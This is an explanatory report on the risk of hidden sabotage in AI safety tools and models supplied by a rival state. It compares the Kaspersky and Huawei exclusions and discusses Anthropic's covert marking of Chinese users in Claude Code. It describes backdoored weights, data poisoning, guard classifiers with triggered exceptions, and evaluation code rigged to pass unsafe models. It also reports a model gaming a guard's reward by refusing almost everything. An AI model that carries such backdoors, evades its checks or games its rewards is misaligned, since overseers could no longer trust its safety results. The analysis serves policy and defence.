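# Fear of hidden sabotage in AI safety tools and models supplied by a rival state

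## What a rival can supply and what could be hidden in it

An AI accident in one country can do damage in another, so a government may want to share safety methods even with a rival. But the supplier of software or a trained model could hide something harmful in it, and the recipient may have no way of finding out. Several governments have excluded Kaspersky's antivirus software and Huawei's network equipment over this kind of risk. Hidden sabotage is harder to detect in a trained model, because nobody can read one the way an engineer reads a program.

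Exchange of AI safety tools and models between governments is still mostly hypothetical. After the September 2026 summit, the United States and China agreed to keep talking about advanced AI and to set up a channel for reporting dangerous incidents, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. The experts in that report expected no technological cooperation, and President Trump does not want to share the American lead. Chinese and American companies, however, already publish safety tools that people in either country can download.

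Suppose country A offers its rival, country B, a paper describing a safety method, some evaluation code, a guard classifier, and the weights of a model that A has already trained to be safe. Either letter can also stand for a firm under that country's law. A safety tool here means software or a model that people use to test, screen or correct another AI system. The reasoning should be the same whether A is China and B is the United States or the reverse.

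### The four items

A paper is the simplest thing a rival can supply. It contains words, formulas and perhaps a sketch of an algorithm, and nothing in it runs on B's machines. Rivals have shared ideas of this kind before. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) write that in the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent an unauthorised nuclear detonation. The early devices were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets.

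A saboteur who can only send a paper has to put the sabotage in the idea itself. The method would work in every experiment the paper reports but fail in some situation that A's researchers have identified and not mentioned. Bucknall and colleagues describe the closest example in the literature, a "verification backdoor", in which rivals jointly design a mechanism for checking that each keeps an agreement, and one of them covertly builds in a way to feign compliance. They think the difficulty of hiding such a backdoor depends heavily on the mechanism. They propose developing the mechanism in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws.

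Evaluation code is software that gives a model test tasks, records its answers and scores them. Two examples are Inspect, from the UK AI Safety Institute, and Moonshot, from Singapore's AI Verify Foundation. A network of national institutes used both in a pilot testing exercise. Programmers write such software as source code, which is text that other programmers can read.

A rival could sabotage evaluation code as it could any other software. The code needs access to B's unreleased model to test it, and it may well run on a network where B keeps other things worth stealing. A few added lines could copy the results to a server abroad or leave a way in for later. A rival could also sabotage the code in a way specific to evaluation, by making it report that an unsafe model is safe. The code might count some dangerous answers as refusals, or word the hard questions so badly that the model performs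 poorly and looks harmless. Bucknall and colleagues count shared infrastructure and evaluations among the more challenging areas for cooperation, partly because a collaborator could tamper with the systems. They are much less worried about a jointly written benchmark, which is little more than a list of questions with a marking scheme.

The guard classifier is itself a model, which labels requests or answers as harmful or harmless so that an operator can block the harmful ones. *TWGuard* (Chu, Wang and Huang, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the guard intercepts a user's request before the main model receives it. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a Chinese guard that anyone may use. It comes in three sizes, covers 119 languages and dialects, and sorts text into safe, controversial and unsafe, with nine categories of harm that range from violence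 to "Politically Sensitive Topics". *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) explains that OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard instead labels content under a policy that the user supplies. Country B could therefore write its own rules for it.

A sabotaged guard would block the usual requests for bomb recipes but allow harmful requests that contained a phrase, or concerned a subject, that A had chosen. Writing one's own policy would not guarantee protection, because A could train the guard to ignore the policy in those cases.

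The last thing a rival could supply is aligned weights, which are the weights of a model already trained to follow intended goals and refuse harmful requests. Weights are the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves, including whether it refuses to discuss explosives. The largest Qwen3Guard model has eight billion of them. The program that runs a language model is fairly short and mostly uses these numbers to multiply and add. Training adjusts the weights little by little until the model's outputs are what the trainer wanted.

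Rozenshtein (2024) contrasts source code, which humans use to express ideas to each other, with weights, which function mainly as instructions for a machine. Suppose A wants a program to misbehave after a certain date. In source code, this takes a line that compares today's date with a stored one, and a patient reader has some chance of finding it even if A has disguised it. A set of weights has no such line. The tendency is spread over many numbers, most of which also contribute to harmless behavior, and a person who read all eight billion would learn almost nothing. B's engineers learn what the model does by running it, and only for the inputs they try.

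### Backdoors, and how they get in

A backdoor is behaviour or access deliberately built into a system without the recipient's knowledge. The input or circumstance that activates it is called the trigger. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI systems, describes a backdoored model as one that behaves normally on inputs without the trigger and as the attacker chose on inputs with it. In the attacks that *From Prompt Injection to Persistent Control* (2026) studies, the trigger is the state of an AI agent's workspace rather than a secret word. It might be a rule the agent stored earlier, or an instruction split across several files that each look harmless.

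The usual way to plant a backdoor in weights is data poisoning, which means placing chosen examples in the training data so that the model learns a hidden behaviour. A supplier can add the examples itself. An outsider can also add them by leaving text where A's data collectors will pick it up, in which case A hands over the backdoored model in good faith. Researchers have built backdoored models for study, and some of these kept their hidden behaviour through later safety training.

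A weights file can also carry ordinary malware, because some file formats allow the file to run code on the machine that loads it. A newer format, SafeTensors, reduces that risk but, according to the survey, does nothing about malicious behaviour in the model itself.

How much B can find out depends on what A releases with the weights. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, but the developer may keep the training data and code. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, lists Meta, Google and Microsoft among the developers that have released such models. Fierce Network's *Open-weight AI vs. open-source AI* points out that buyers may see too little of how the developer built a model like this to judge its security. A fully open model comes with its weights, training data, training code and intermediate checkpoints (copies saved during training). In a letter defending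 open weights, Microsoft (2026) argues that they let a broad community examine a model's behaviour and find its vulnerabilities. Microsoft has a stake in the matter, but the claim holds for any behaviour that somebody thinks to test. A saboteur would therefore try to choose a trigger that no tester would think of.

### Updates and dependence

All of these items except the paper need regular updates to stay effective. People invent new ways to phrase harmful requests, and a guard that hasn't learned them will miss more of them. B would therefore depend on A for updates, which A could alter, or stop in a crisis.

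Semafor's *Chinese open-weight models reignite AI safety debate* quotes Samm Sacks, an expert on Chinese technology, who argues that safety depends on who owns and operates the server and has little to do with who made the model. This is largely right for data leaks. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* notes that customers can run open-weight models on their own infrastructure, and a supplier cannot change a copy stored there. But a backdoor in the weights would be present on any server B chose, because it is part of the model file.

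A check of one version of a tool is worth little for the next version. In July 2026, China's industry ministry warned that Claude Code, a coding tool from the American company Anthropic, could send a user's data to a remote server without consent. *China and the US now warn against each other's AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the alert covered versions 2.1.91 to 2.1.196 and told users to uninstall or upgrade. Users who upgraded were installing another version from the supplier whose product the ministry had just warned them about. Anthropic did not answer a request for comment from CNBC, which first reported the story. In the same week, two committees of the US House of Representatives were investigating American companies that build on Chinese models.

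### Why safety tools are a special case

Most of this applies to any imported software, but safety tools are riskier because they handle unusually sensitive material. A guard processes every request and answer that passes through the system, and an evaluation of hacking ability, for example, records the answers a state would most want to keep secret.

The other problem is that people act on a safety tool's results. A faulty translation program gives B bad translations, but a faulty evaluation leads B to trust a model it should have contained. B may then use that model to work on other models.

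The Qwen Team's own research shows how an error in a guard model could spread to another model. The team used Qwen3Guard to train a separate model, Qwen3-4B. In the simplest version of the experiment, Qwen3-4B earned a reward of 1 when the guard labelled both its reasoning and its answer safe, and 0 otherwise, and training made the rewarded behaviour more common. Two other models, acting as judges, then rated nearly all its answers safe. But its refusal rate also rose from 12.9 to 96.6 percent in the mode without step-by-step reasoning, because refusing is an easy way to earn a safe label. A second reward, which also counted helpfulness and penalised refusals, brought the refusal rate down to 5.3 percent.

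So the student model learned what the guard rewarded, whether or not the designers wanted it. If the guard had a planted exception that counted harmful answers on one subject as safe, the student would get full reward for those answers, and this reward would never discourage them. Country B would then have a safety gap in a model that it trained itself and that A never touched.

The Qwen Team recognized a version of this risk and did not grade the result with the guard that had supplied the rewards. It used two other judges. One was WildGuard, a classifier from a different group. The other was a larger Qwen model, which a suspicious recipient could hardly consider independent.

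### Sabotage, defects and inherited values

A supplied tool can do harm through deliberate sabotage, careless defects or inherited values. Deliberate sabotage is a flaw that the supplier added, or knew about and kept quiet, to harm the recipient or gain leverage over it. A careless defect is an unintentional flaw. Inherited values are the supplier's political or moral judgements, which the tool picks up from its training data and from the people or models that labelled it. The Chinese and American governments both want to influence those judgements. Chinese law requires models to reflect "Core Socialist Values", and in the view of The Decoder's *Trump science advisor says Chinese actors are copying American AI*, the Trump administration wants American developers to build in its own political messaging under the name of neutrality. Values can also pass between models through distillation,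 which trains one model on another's outputs. Older Qwen models labelled much of the data for Qwen3Guard, and a larger one then acted as the teacher and corrected the labels.

Sabotage and ordinary gaps in training data can look alike from outside. Chu and colleagues, who work at the Taiwanese company Chunghwa Telecom, tested several guard models on 665 prompts drawn mostly from real Taiwanese internet use. Meta's Llama Guard missed 58 of the unsafe prompts, or 43.6 percent. The researchers found that about 69 percent of the misses used a gossipy question format from local internet slang, which common Chinese training texts hardly contain. A suspicious official in Taipei who saw only the misses might think the American tool was designed to let through abuse aimed at Taiwanese people.

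Qwen3Guard erred in the other direction. In its strict setting, which counts "controversial" as unsafe, it raised 21 false alarms, 18 of them about politics. One of the blocked prompts asked a model to speak as Taiwan's president and give a neutral statement on the war in Ukraine. This looks like inherited values, though the alarms were false by the standards of Taiwanese annotators. The American tools fail by the Qwen Team's standards. On the team's in-house set of Chinese political prompts, Llama Guard and three other American guards got F1 scores between about 6 and 20 out of 100, while Qwen3Guard in strict mode got 84 to 89. (F1 combines the share of harmful prompts that a guard catches with the share of its alarms that are correct.) An official in Beijing could read those scores as proof that American guards let hostile propaganda through by design.

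The hardest case so far to interpret comes from the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton, which in May 2026 had four Chinese models and one American model write code for users with different invented identities. Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* (2026) reports that three of the four Chinese models produced more security flaws when the user appeared to work for the US government. Qwen3-Coder was the most extreme, with roughly 130 percent more than for a neutral user, while the American model, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote safer code for the government. Sabotage would look like this, but the fourth Chinese model, Kimi K2.5, had the lowest vulnerability score of all five, which fits badly with centrally directed sabotage. Booz Allen says that its evidence does not show backdoors or deliberate insertion, and points to how the models were built,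 including training data under Chinese information controls. It also calls the results a snapshot from a single experiment.

A model's weights don't show whether a flaw was deliberate. The recipient sees inputs and outputs, and a competent saboteur would pick a flaw that could pass for a mistake. B can still fix some flaws without knowing the motive behind them. Chu and colleagues retrained Llama Guard on 16,267 local examples, using a single graphics processor, and raised the share of unsafe prompts it caught from 56 to 94 percent. But they could repair those faults only because their own data contained examples of them. A careless defect tends to turn up in ordinary use sooner or later, whereas a saboteur picks one that the recipient's data will not reveal. Motive therefore matters, at least for deciding how hard B should look.

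### What country B can check

Country B can inspect an item by reading it or trying it out, rerun the process A used to make it and compare the results, or rebuild the item for itself. For software, rerunning relies on a reproducible build, a build process that produces a bit-for-bit identical program whenever the same source code is compiled in the same specified environment. Independent re-derivation means rebuilding a published method with one's own code, data and base model, without the supplier's files. The retrained Llama Guard does not qualify because it started from Meta's weights.

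| Item from country A | What B can inspect | What B can rerun | What B can rebuild |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper on a safety method | Every claim and formula, though not what A left out | The reported experiments, if the paper gives enough detail | The whole method, by independent re-derivation |
| Evaluation code | Every line, if A hands over the source code | The build, if it is reproducible, and the tests themselves | An equivalent program, for the price of the engineers' time |
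| Guard classifier | Its answers to the inputs B tries; the weights only as numbers | The training, only if A also releases the data and training code | A guard of B's own, from B's own labelled examples and base model |
| Aligned weights | The model's behaviour on the inputs B tries; the weights only as numbers | The training, only for a fully open model and at great expense | A different model trained from scratch, which leaves little use for A's |

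## Why governments excluded Kaspersky and Huawei

Governments have already faced the same decision as country B about ordinary software and network equipment. The best-documented cases are Kaspersky, a Moscow antivirus company, and Huawei, a Chinese telecommunications equipment maker. The American and British officials who excluded them were concerned mostly about what a rival government could make the companies do, and did not base the decision on any backdoor that had been found.

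### The 2017 ban in federal agencies

Antivirus software is probably the closest everyday equivalent of a guard classifier. It scans what passes through a computer for threats, and most users have to trust the results. In September 2017 the Department of Homeland Security's directive *BOD 17-01* gave US federal agencies 30 days to find Kaspersky products on their systems, 60 to plan their removal and 90 to begin it. Fourteen agencies reported that year that their searches had found Kaspersky products.

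*Kaspersky Lab, Inc. v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2018), the first ruling on Kaspersky's legal challenge, by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, sets out the department's reasons. Antivirus software has broad access to files, and Kaspersky's products automatically sent users' data to servers in Russia or accessible from there. Russian law allowed the intelligence services to compel a company's help, and Russia had a record of hacking American government systems. The department also cited ties between company officials and Russian intelligence.

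Government analysts described several ways the maker of such a product could abuse it. The maker could modify it to overlook a malicious file, or have it copy a document on the pretext of checking for malware. The maker could also install malicious code disguised as a security update, or withhold an update the user needed. A guard classifier that stays connected to its supplier could do harm in much the same ways.

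Elaine Duke, the acting secretary, wrote that these risks "exist regardless of whether" anyone had already used the products for malicious purposes. Under the law, the department needed only a reasonable suspicion of a threat to act. Kaspersky replied that it had no improper relationship with the Russian government, that nobody had evidence of wrongdoing, and that it posed no more risk than similar companies, but Duke kept the directive unchanged. In a later court complaint, Kaspersky pointed out that the department's own officials had told Congress they had no conclusive evidence that the company had ever facilitated a breach of government systems.

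### The statute and the failed court challenge

In December 2017, Congress barred every part of the federal government from using any Kaspersky hardware, software or services, starting in October 2018. The ban, in section 1634 of that year's defence act, also covered the military and intelligence systems that the directive had exempted. Kaspersky sued, arguing that the section was a bill of attainder, a law that punishes a named party without a trial, which the US Constitution forbids.

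Kaspersky lost its court challenge in May 2018 and its appeal that November. In *Kaspersky Lab, Inc. v. United States Department of Homeland Security*, Tatel (2018), writing for the appeals court, asked whether the law served a purpose other than punishment, and whether its burden was so disproportionate that this purpose looked like a pretext. He accepted that Congress could not know whether the products would ever have caused harm. But he considered the probability "not insignificant" and the possible damage great, and he thought Congress did not have to wait for it to happen.

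Kaspersky had suggested that Congress could have set an expiry date on the ban, let agencies use the products if the company left Russia, or banned the software but not the services. Tatel found that each of these milder measures would either protect federal computers less well or help Kaspersky very little. He also rejected the complaint that Congress had singled the company out, because experts had warned about Kaspersky and not about the other security firms that operate in Russia.

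The ruling is weaker support for the government's fears than it may seem. The judges were deciding whether Congress had punished Kaspersky. They did not test the software, and they gave Congress considerable latitude in reading the evidence. The ban also affected little of Kaspersky's business. Federal licences were worth less than $54,000, about 0.03 percent of the company's annual US sales, and everyone else in America could still buy the products. Courthouse News quotes the appeals court's comparison of the ban with "a customer's decision to take its business elsewhere". In 2024 the government extended the ban to all other US customers.

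### The Final Determination of 2024

In June 2024 the Commerce Department banned Kaspersky from selling antivirus and cybersecurity products to anyone in the United States. New sales had to stop in July and updates at the end of September. Existing users could keep using the software at their own risk. Commerce had opened the case after a referral from the Justice Department in 2021. According to the law firm Covington, this was the department's first final ban under a 2019 executive order on foreign technology.

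The official reasoning is in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Final Determination*, which the bureau issued as the branch of Commerce that handles such cases. It rests on four features of the product and its maker:

- **Russian jurisdiction.** Kaspersky develops much of its software in Russia, and its founder, majority owner and chief executive lives there. (These are one man, Eugene Kaspersky.) The company did not dispute that it must comply with requests from the FSB, the Russian security service.
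- **Deep access.** Antivirus software runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, and from there it can reach everything on the device. The access that lets it find a virus would also let it read or alter a document.
- **Control of updates.** Kaspersky could deliver malware in an update. It could also delay the signatures by which the software recognises new malware, and leave chosen customers open to attack.
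- **Access to user data.** The software can send suspicious files and details of the user's machine to the company for analysis. Kaspersky decides what counts as suspicious and can change the criteria daily, so it could use them to search for sensitive material.

The bureau added that some firms build Kaspersky's code into products sold under other names, so users may not know they are running it. It also set aside the question of how well the software caught viruses. A product could protect its customers from ordinary criminals and still give Russia a way to harm the United States.

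### What Kaspersky offered

Kaspersky had been trying for years to answer such fears by opening itself to inspection. Its Global Transparency Initiative includes centres where outsiders can examine its source code, software updates and threat-detection rules. During the Commerce investigation, it proposed a more thorough measure, which Eugene Kaspersky later described in the company's *A shield of trust*.

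Under this plan, Kaspersky would process local users' data in their own country and restrict access by staff elsewhere. The company said it already ran one of its services this way in Saudi Arabia. An independent reviewer would check the data Kaspersky received, and a reviewer reporting to the local regulator would check the code and detection rules it sent out. In the strictest version, nothing could reach a customer's machine until the reviewer had approved and signed it. The reviewer would also get the full source code with its history, and a copy of the system Kaspersky uses to turn source code into finished programs, and could then build the program independently and compare it with the one customers received.

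Kaspersky's offer was serious, and few suppliers of any nationality make one like it. The Bureau of Industry and Security still held that the proposed measures would not be enough, even combined. Changes to staffing in America would leave the American business tied to Russia, and employees in Russia could still reach its systems. The rules that protected user data were internal policies, which Kaspersky's leaders could change at will and its engineers could get round by designing a weakness into the code. Kaspersky did most of its software design outside the United States.

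The bureau's last objection was that Kaspersky could do harm without sending anything malicious. It could withhold a malware signature, or it could tell Russian hackers which devices ran which software, along with any unpublished flaws its researchers had found, and the hackers could use that information to attack the devices.

### How well Commerce's reasoning holds up

The point about withholding is the hardest for Kaspersky to answer. A reviewer who reads every update sees only what the company sends, and could not notice a missing signature without knowing what Kaspersky's researchers had discovered and when. The reviewer could at least confirm that all customers received the same files, which would make it difficult to withhold signatures from a single target. A delay for the whole country would be harder to prove, though comparison with rival antivirus products might reveal it.

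The bureau held that Kaspersky's proposed measures did nothing about the ability of staff in Russia to reach the systems, but the plan Kaspersky published includes controls on that access. The bureau withheld the appendix with its detailed answers because it contains confidential business information, so outsiders can't tell whether the controls were too weak or came too late. Kaspersky's claim that the government "simply ignored" its proposal seems unfair, since the bureau met with the company several times, asked for further details and reported considering each measure.

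Commerce also objected that none of the measures on user data would be "completely effective", a standard that no review of a large, constantly changing program could meet. An American antivirus product would fail the same test if Russia or China applied it. Kaspersky differed from its American competitors in the government it had to obey, so its only real remedy was to stop being a Russian company.

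In its response to the ban, Kaspersky (2024) complained that Commerce had relied on "theoretical concerns" and the geopolitical climate instead of evaluating the products. The public record largely supports this description. But Risky Business' *Kaspersky finally evicted from the US* reports a more direct accusation that week, when Commerce put three Kaspersky entities on its export blacklist, the Entity List, for cooperating with Russian military and intelligence authorities. Helping a government's spies is different from sabotaging a customer's antivirus software, though it would make sabotage easier to believe.

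In September 2024, Kaspersky unintentionally showed what control over updates allows when it sent its American customers an update that removed its own software and installed UltraAV, another company's product. SC Media's *Kaspersky automatically installs UltraAV, deletes itself on US machines* puts the number of machines at nearly a million. TechRadar's *US Kaspersky customers report replacement antivirus forcibly installed following ban* quotes Rob Joyce, a former head of cybersecurity at the National Security Agency: "They had total control of your machine." UltraAV answered that customers had received several notices and could have cancelled. The purpose was apparently harmless, to avoid a gap in protection, but many people found a program on their computers that they had never chosen, and any supplier with the same access could do the same.

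### Huawei in the United States

In 2011 Huawei published an open letter that denied any security problem and invited the US government to investigate it. The House Intelligence Committee then investigated both Huawei and ZTE, a smaller Chinese manufacturer. Its *Investigative Report on the U.S. National Security Issues Posed by Chinese Telecommunications* (Rogers and Ruppersberger, 2012) concluded that China had the means, opportunity and motive to use telecommunications companies for malicious purposes.

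The committee was dissatisfied with the companies' cooperation. *US report warns about working with Huawei and ZTE* (The Fonecast, 2012) quotes its concession that their failure to provide satisfactory evidence "does not prove wrongdoing", but the committee still counted that failure against them. *U.S. warns telcos not to buy gear from Chinese firms* (McGrath, 2012) quotes its verdict that the two companies "cannot be trusted to be free of foreign state influence". The committee wanted government systems to exclude their equipment and urged private operators to buy elsewhere.

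Probably no evidence could have satisfied this test. Huawei could open its accounts and name its shareholders, but it could not prove that the Chinese government would never give it an order, because that depends on the government.

Binding rules followed in 2018, when Congress barred federal agencies from buying Huawei and ZTE equipment and from dealing with contractors that relied on it. In 2022 the Federal Communications Commission, which must approve radio equipment before anyone can sell it in the United States, stopped approving new models from either company.

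Small and rural operators kept buying Huawei equipment after 2012 because it was cheap and it worked, according to a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party. Congress eventually had to fund a $5 billion programme to "rip and replace" it. The two committees now see the same pattern in Chinese AI models, and think it will be worse, since a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products. Unlike radio masts, these copies can't be counted by physical inspection.

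### Britain's change of mind

Britain provides the best test of how much these decisions depended on discovered flaws, because it had a centre for inspecting Huawei's code. For years, British officials believed they could manage the risk. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) still held this view after the United States put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019. Its advice of January 2020 treated Huawei as a high-risk vendor that could supply the outer parts of a network under restrictions. The government kept Huawei out of the sensitive core.

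On 15 May 2020 the United States tightened its sanctions on Huawei, limiting the company's ability to make products with American technology or software, which includes much of what goes into advanced chips. Two months later Oliver Dowden, the minister responsible, told Parliament that the NCSC had significantly changed its assessment. He said Huawei's supply chain had become so uncertain that Britain could no longer be confident of guaranteeing the security of the company's future 5G equipment (Dowden, 2020, *2020 Statement on Huawei*). He did not report a backdoor. Huawei would have to find other components, and British inspectors could rely less on their knowledge of its existing products when assessing new ones.

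The decision went further than this reasoning. According to ISPA's *Political Monitor 17/07/2020* (2020), a bulletin from the British internet providers' association, the new risk assessment applied only to new equipment that the sanctions affected. But the UK government's *Huawei to be removed from UK 5G networks by 2027* announced a ban on buying any new Huawei 5G equipment after 2020 and gave operators until the end of 2027 to remove what they already had, including equipment that the NCSC had considered manageable six months before. American sanctions explain the timing and the ban on purchases, but they do not by themselves explain the removal of older equipment. The wish for a permanent break with a high-risk supplier must have contributed to that. Ministers expected the 2020 restrictions to cost up to £2 billion and to delay the 5G network by two or three years.

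Country B could end up in Britain's position with a safety tool. It might spend years learning to check A's guard classifier, only for a third country's export controls to force A to retrain the classifier on different chips or with different data. B would then have to start checking again, even if the new version contained no sabotage.

### The European Union and China

The European Union has relied mainly on recommendations. In its 5G toolbox of January 2020, it advised member states to judge each supplier partly by how easily a foreign government could interfere with it, and to keep high-risk suppliers away from critical parts of the network. Member states applied this advice unevenly. In 2023 the European Commission declared that Huawei and ZTE posed materially higher risks than other suppliers. In January 2026 it proposed a revised Cybersecurity Act that would make restrictions on high-risk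 suppliers compulsory in mobile networks and other critical sectors. The European Parliament and the member states must agree to the proposal before it can become law.

China began excluding foreign security software before the United States did. In 2014, according to Chinese state media, the government's procurement office dropped the American company Symantec and the Russian company Kaspersky from its list of approved antivirus suppliers, leaving only Chinese firms. Chinese officials evidently did not consider a Russian supplier safe just because it wasn't American.

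In January 2026 Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that Chinese authorities had told domestic companies to stop using security software from about a dozen American and Israeli firms, including Palo Alto Networks, Fortinet and Check Point. One source said the authorities feared that the software could collect confidential information and send it abroad. The measure is harder to assess because Beijing published no reasoning comparable to the Commerce Department's.

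Chinese fears about American security products mirror American fears about Kaspersky. A firewall from Palo Alto Networks inspects a company's traffic and takes regular updates from a supplier that American courts and agencies can compel to assist them. If the Commerce Department's case against Kaspersky is convincing, a Chinese case against this firewall should be at least respectable. American companies can challenge government demands in independent courts, which gives their customers some protection. But those courts can hear secret surveillance cases, and a Chinese ministry has no reason to expect them to put its interests first.

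### The argument and its limits

Both decisions rest on the same argument: the supplier is subject to a government that may want to do harm, its product has enough access to do serious damage, and the supplier can change the product after the customer has checked it. If all of this is true, a clean record offers little protection, because the supplier may behave differently once it is ordered to do harm.

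The case for exclusion also depends on how much the customer gives up by excluding the product. Let p be the probability that the rival will use the product for sabotage, L the loss if it does, and V the value of the product over the next best choice. Exclusion makes sense when p × L is greater than V. Tatel reasoned similarly when he weighed a "not insignificant" probability against a very large harm. V was tiny for federal agencies because they could buy another antivirus program, so even a small p was enough to justify exclusion. V was much larger for rural telephone companies, which is why they kept buying Huawei.

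Nobody in these cases estimated p. The officials based their judgement on evidence that Russia and China were capable of sabotage and had reasons to attempt it. Jurisdiction alone can't settle the matter either, because it applies equally to a Chinese antivirus program and a Chinese textbook. The access a product has and the updates it receives are more useful distinctions, and they differ greatly among the four items that country A offers country B.

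A guard classifier that A runs on its own servers, or updates over the internet, is as exposed as Kaspersky's software. The review that Kaspersky proposed would work less well for a classifier, because a reviewer can read an antivirus rule but not a new set of weights.

Evaluation code poses less risk if B takes a single version of the source and runs it on an isolated network, because A then cannot alter the code or receive what it records. Any flaw must have been there on delivery, and B's engineers can search for it for as long as they like.

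The third part of the argument doesn't apply to aligned weights as long as B runs its own copy on machines with no outside connection, because an order from A's government the following year can't reach that copy. Kaspersky's American users, by contrast, depended on Moscow every day. But a backdoor already in the weights would remain, and a trigger in an ordinary document given to the model could activate it without an update from A. B would therefore have to work out what A had already done, which Commerce could largely avoid with Kaspersky.

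V can also be larger for AI safety tools. Commerce could disregard how well Kaspersky caught viruses because other products caught them too. If A has a method that prevents a dangerous AI accident and B has nothing comparable, V includes the accidents the method would prevent in B, and perhaps those that would otherwise spread to A. A small p may then no longer justify refusal.

The argument for exclusion is weakest against a published method, and the American government seems to have treated information differently from software in Kaspersky's case. The 2017 directive did not cover the company's threat intelligence or security training. The Bureau of Industry and Security likewise exempted those services and Kaspersky's consulting from the 2024 ban, as long as they were "purely informational or educational in nature". Kaspersky may therefore still tell an American company how to recognise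 an attack, but may not sell it a program that does so automatically. The advice could be false, but the American company can check it before acting on it, and the advice gives Kaspersky no access to the company's computers.

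## What AI suppliers have done to rival users, and whether sabotage would pay

Officials excluded Kaspersky and Huawei over what a supplier might do, whereas there is now some evidence of how AI suppliers have acted. In 2026 Anthropic confirmed that it had put hidden code in a popular product to spot Chinese users, and three US agencies advised American companies to covertly alter their models' answers to customers they suspect of copying the models. Both make the fear of sabotage easier to understand, though neither is sabotage of a safety tool.

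### The hidden marker in Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can read files and run commands on a programmer's computer. Anthropic does not offer it in China. Chinese engineers use it anyway through overseas proxies, often at their employers' expense, according to Huang in *China Says It Has Found Security Vulnerabilities in Anthropic's Claude Code*. Some buy access from resellers, who pass their requests on to Anthropic. China's Ministry of State Security warned in June that some resellers stored users' data without adequate encryption, according to Jiang (2026) in *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models*.

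At the end of that month, a Reddit user revealed that Claude Code had been secretly checking for such customers. The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users* dates the start of the checks to version 2.1.91, released on 2 April. A developer who writes under the name Thereallo then took apart version 2.1.196 and published the relevant code.

Claude Code gives the model today's date in a short sentence, and the hidden function changed that sentence's punctuation. Thereallo (2026) explains in *Claude Code Is Steganographically Marking Requests* that the program checked the internet address that received the user's requests. If the address was on a list of Chinese companies and resellers, or contained the name of a Chinese AI lab such as DeepSeek, the program swapped the apostrophe in "Today's" for one of three near-identical characters. If the computer was set to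 Shanghai or Urumqi time, the program also replaced the hyphens in the date with slashes. Anthropic could therefore tell from a marked request which of these three conditions were met, and hardly anyone reading the sentence would have noticed the changes. Anthropic had also scrambled the list of addresses so that a simple text search of the program would not find them.

The function ran only when the user had replaced Anthropic's address with another one. Resellers' customers do this, but so do researchers and companies that send all their traffic through an internal gateway. Thereallo called the marker "not a malicious feature" but thought Anthropic should have announced the check and sent the result in a documented field. Anthropic presumably kept it secret because a reseller could delete a labelled field but would probably leave a date alone. The marker was weak protection, though, because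 anyone who knew about it could defeat it by changing the time zone or the address.

An Anthropic engineer, Thariq Shihipar, confirmed the finding within days. CBS News' *China warns of "security backdoor" in Anthropic AI coding tool* quotes him describing an experiment, begun in March, to "prevent account abuse from unauthorized resellers and protect against distillation". He said that Anthropic had since found stronger protections, had meant to remove the code for a while, and would remove it in the next day's release. Penligent, a security vendor, points out that Anthropic has published no technical account of what its servers did with the markers or how long it kept the data.

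Alibaba, the maker of the Qwen models, banned its staff from using Claude Code at work from 10 July. Business Today's *Alibaba tells employees to stop using Anthropic's Claude Code* quotes a company notice that refers to "back-door risks". Reuters' *Alibaba to ban employees from using Anthropic's coding tool, source says* reports that Anthropic had already accused Alibaba, in June, of the largest known attempt to extract the capabilities of Anthropic's models.

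The industry ministry then issued its warning on 8 July through its National Vulnerability Database. It called the code a "security backdoor" and said the data at risk included a user's region and identity identifiers. It also told organisations to restrict and monitor their development tools' outside connections, according to Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. Anthropic replied that people in China were not supposed to be using the product (Chow, 2026, *Anthropic hits back after China warns of Claude Code 'backdoor' risks*).

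### Was it a backdoor?

Nobody disputes that Anthropic added the code on purpose, used it to identify people connected to China, and did not tell them. People disagree about what to call the code and how much information it sent.

McCann (2026), in *China Calls Claude Code a Security Risk Amid Deepening Anthropic-Alibaba Dispute*, reports that Anthropic describes this as an anti-abuse experiment, not a backdoor. If "backdoor" means any deliberately hidden behaviour, Claude Code had one, and the custom address was part of its trigger. But many engineers use the word only for a secret way into a machine, and the code that Thereallo published did not give Anthropic one. Penligent finds neither "backdoor" nor "hidden tracker" entirely satisfactory.

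The database's mention of identity identifiers is harder to reconcile with the code, because the three answers in the marker could not identify a person. The mention may refer to the user's email address, which could appear in the same block of text, though in plain words.

For country B, the case is evidence of how a supplier may behave. A reputable company singled out users by their connection to a rival country and hid that it was doing so. But the code only collected information, and neither Thereallo nor the Chinese database alleged that Claude Code wrote worse software for the people it marked. Private individuals also found the code about three months after its release without Anthropic's help, which is somewhat reassuring. They could find it because it was in an ordinary program and not in a model's weights.

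### The American advice to alter answers

A supplier that can recognise certain users can also treat them differently. In September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, recommended something similar in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. The agencies allege that six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) have extracted billions of tokens, or fragments of text, from American models since at least late 2024. They say the companies used resellers and shared accounts to get round the American firms' restrictions, and that the Chinese government was likely aware of it.

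Research from China gives the agencies' general claim some support. Belanger (2026), in *Secret Claude tracker shocks users after Anthropic's anti-surveillance stance*, cites researchers at Peking University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences who found substantial evidence of distillation in most of the Chinese models they examined. She also notes that distillation is not illegal and that leading American companies do it too. The complaint is that the Chinese companies broke the terms of use.

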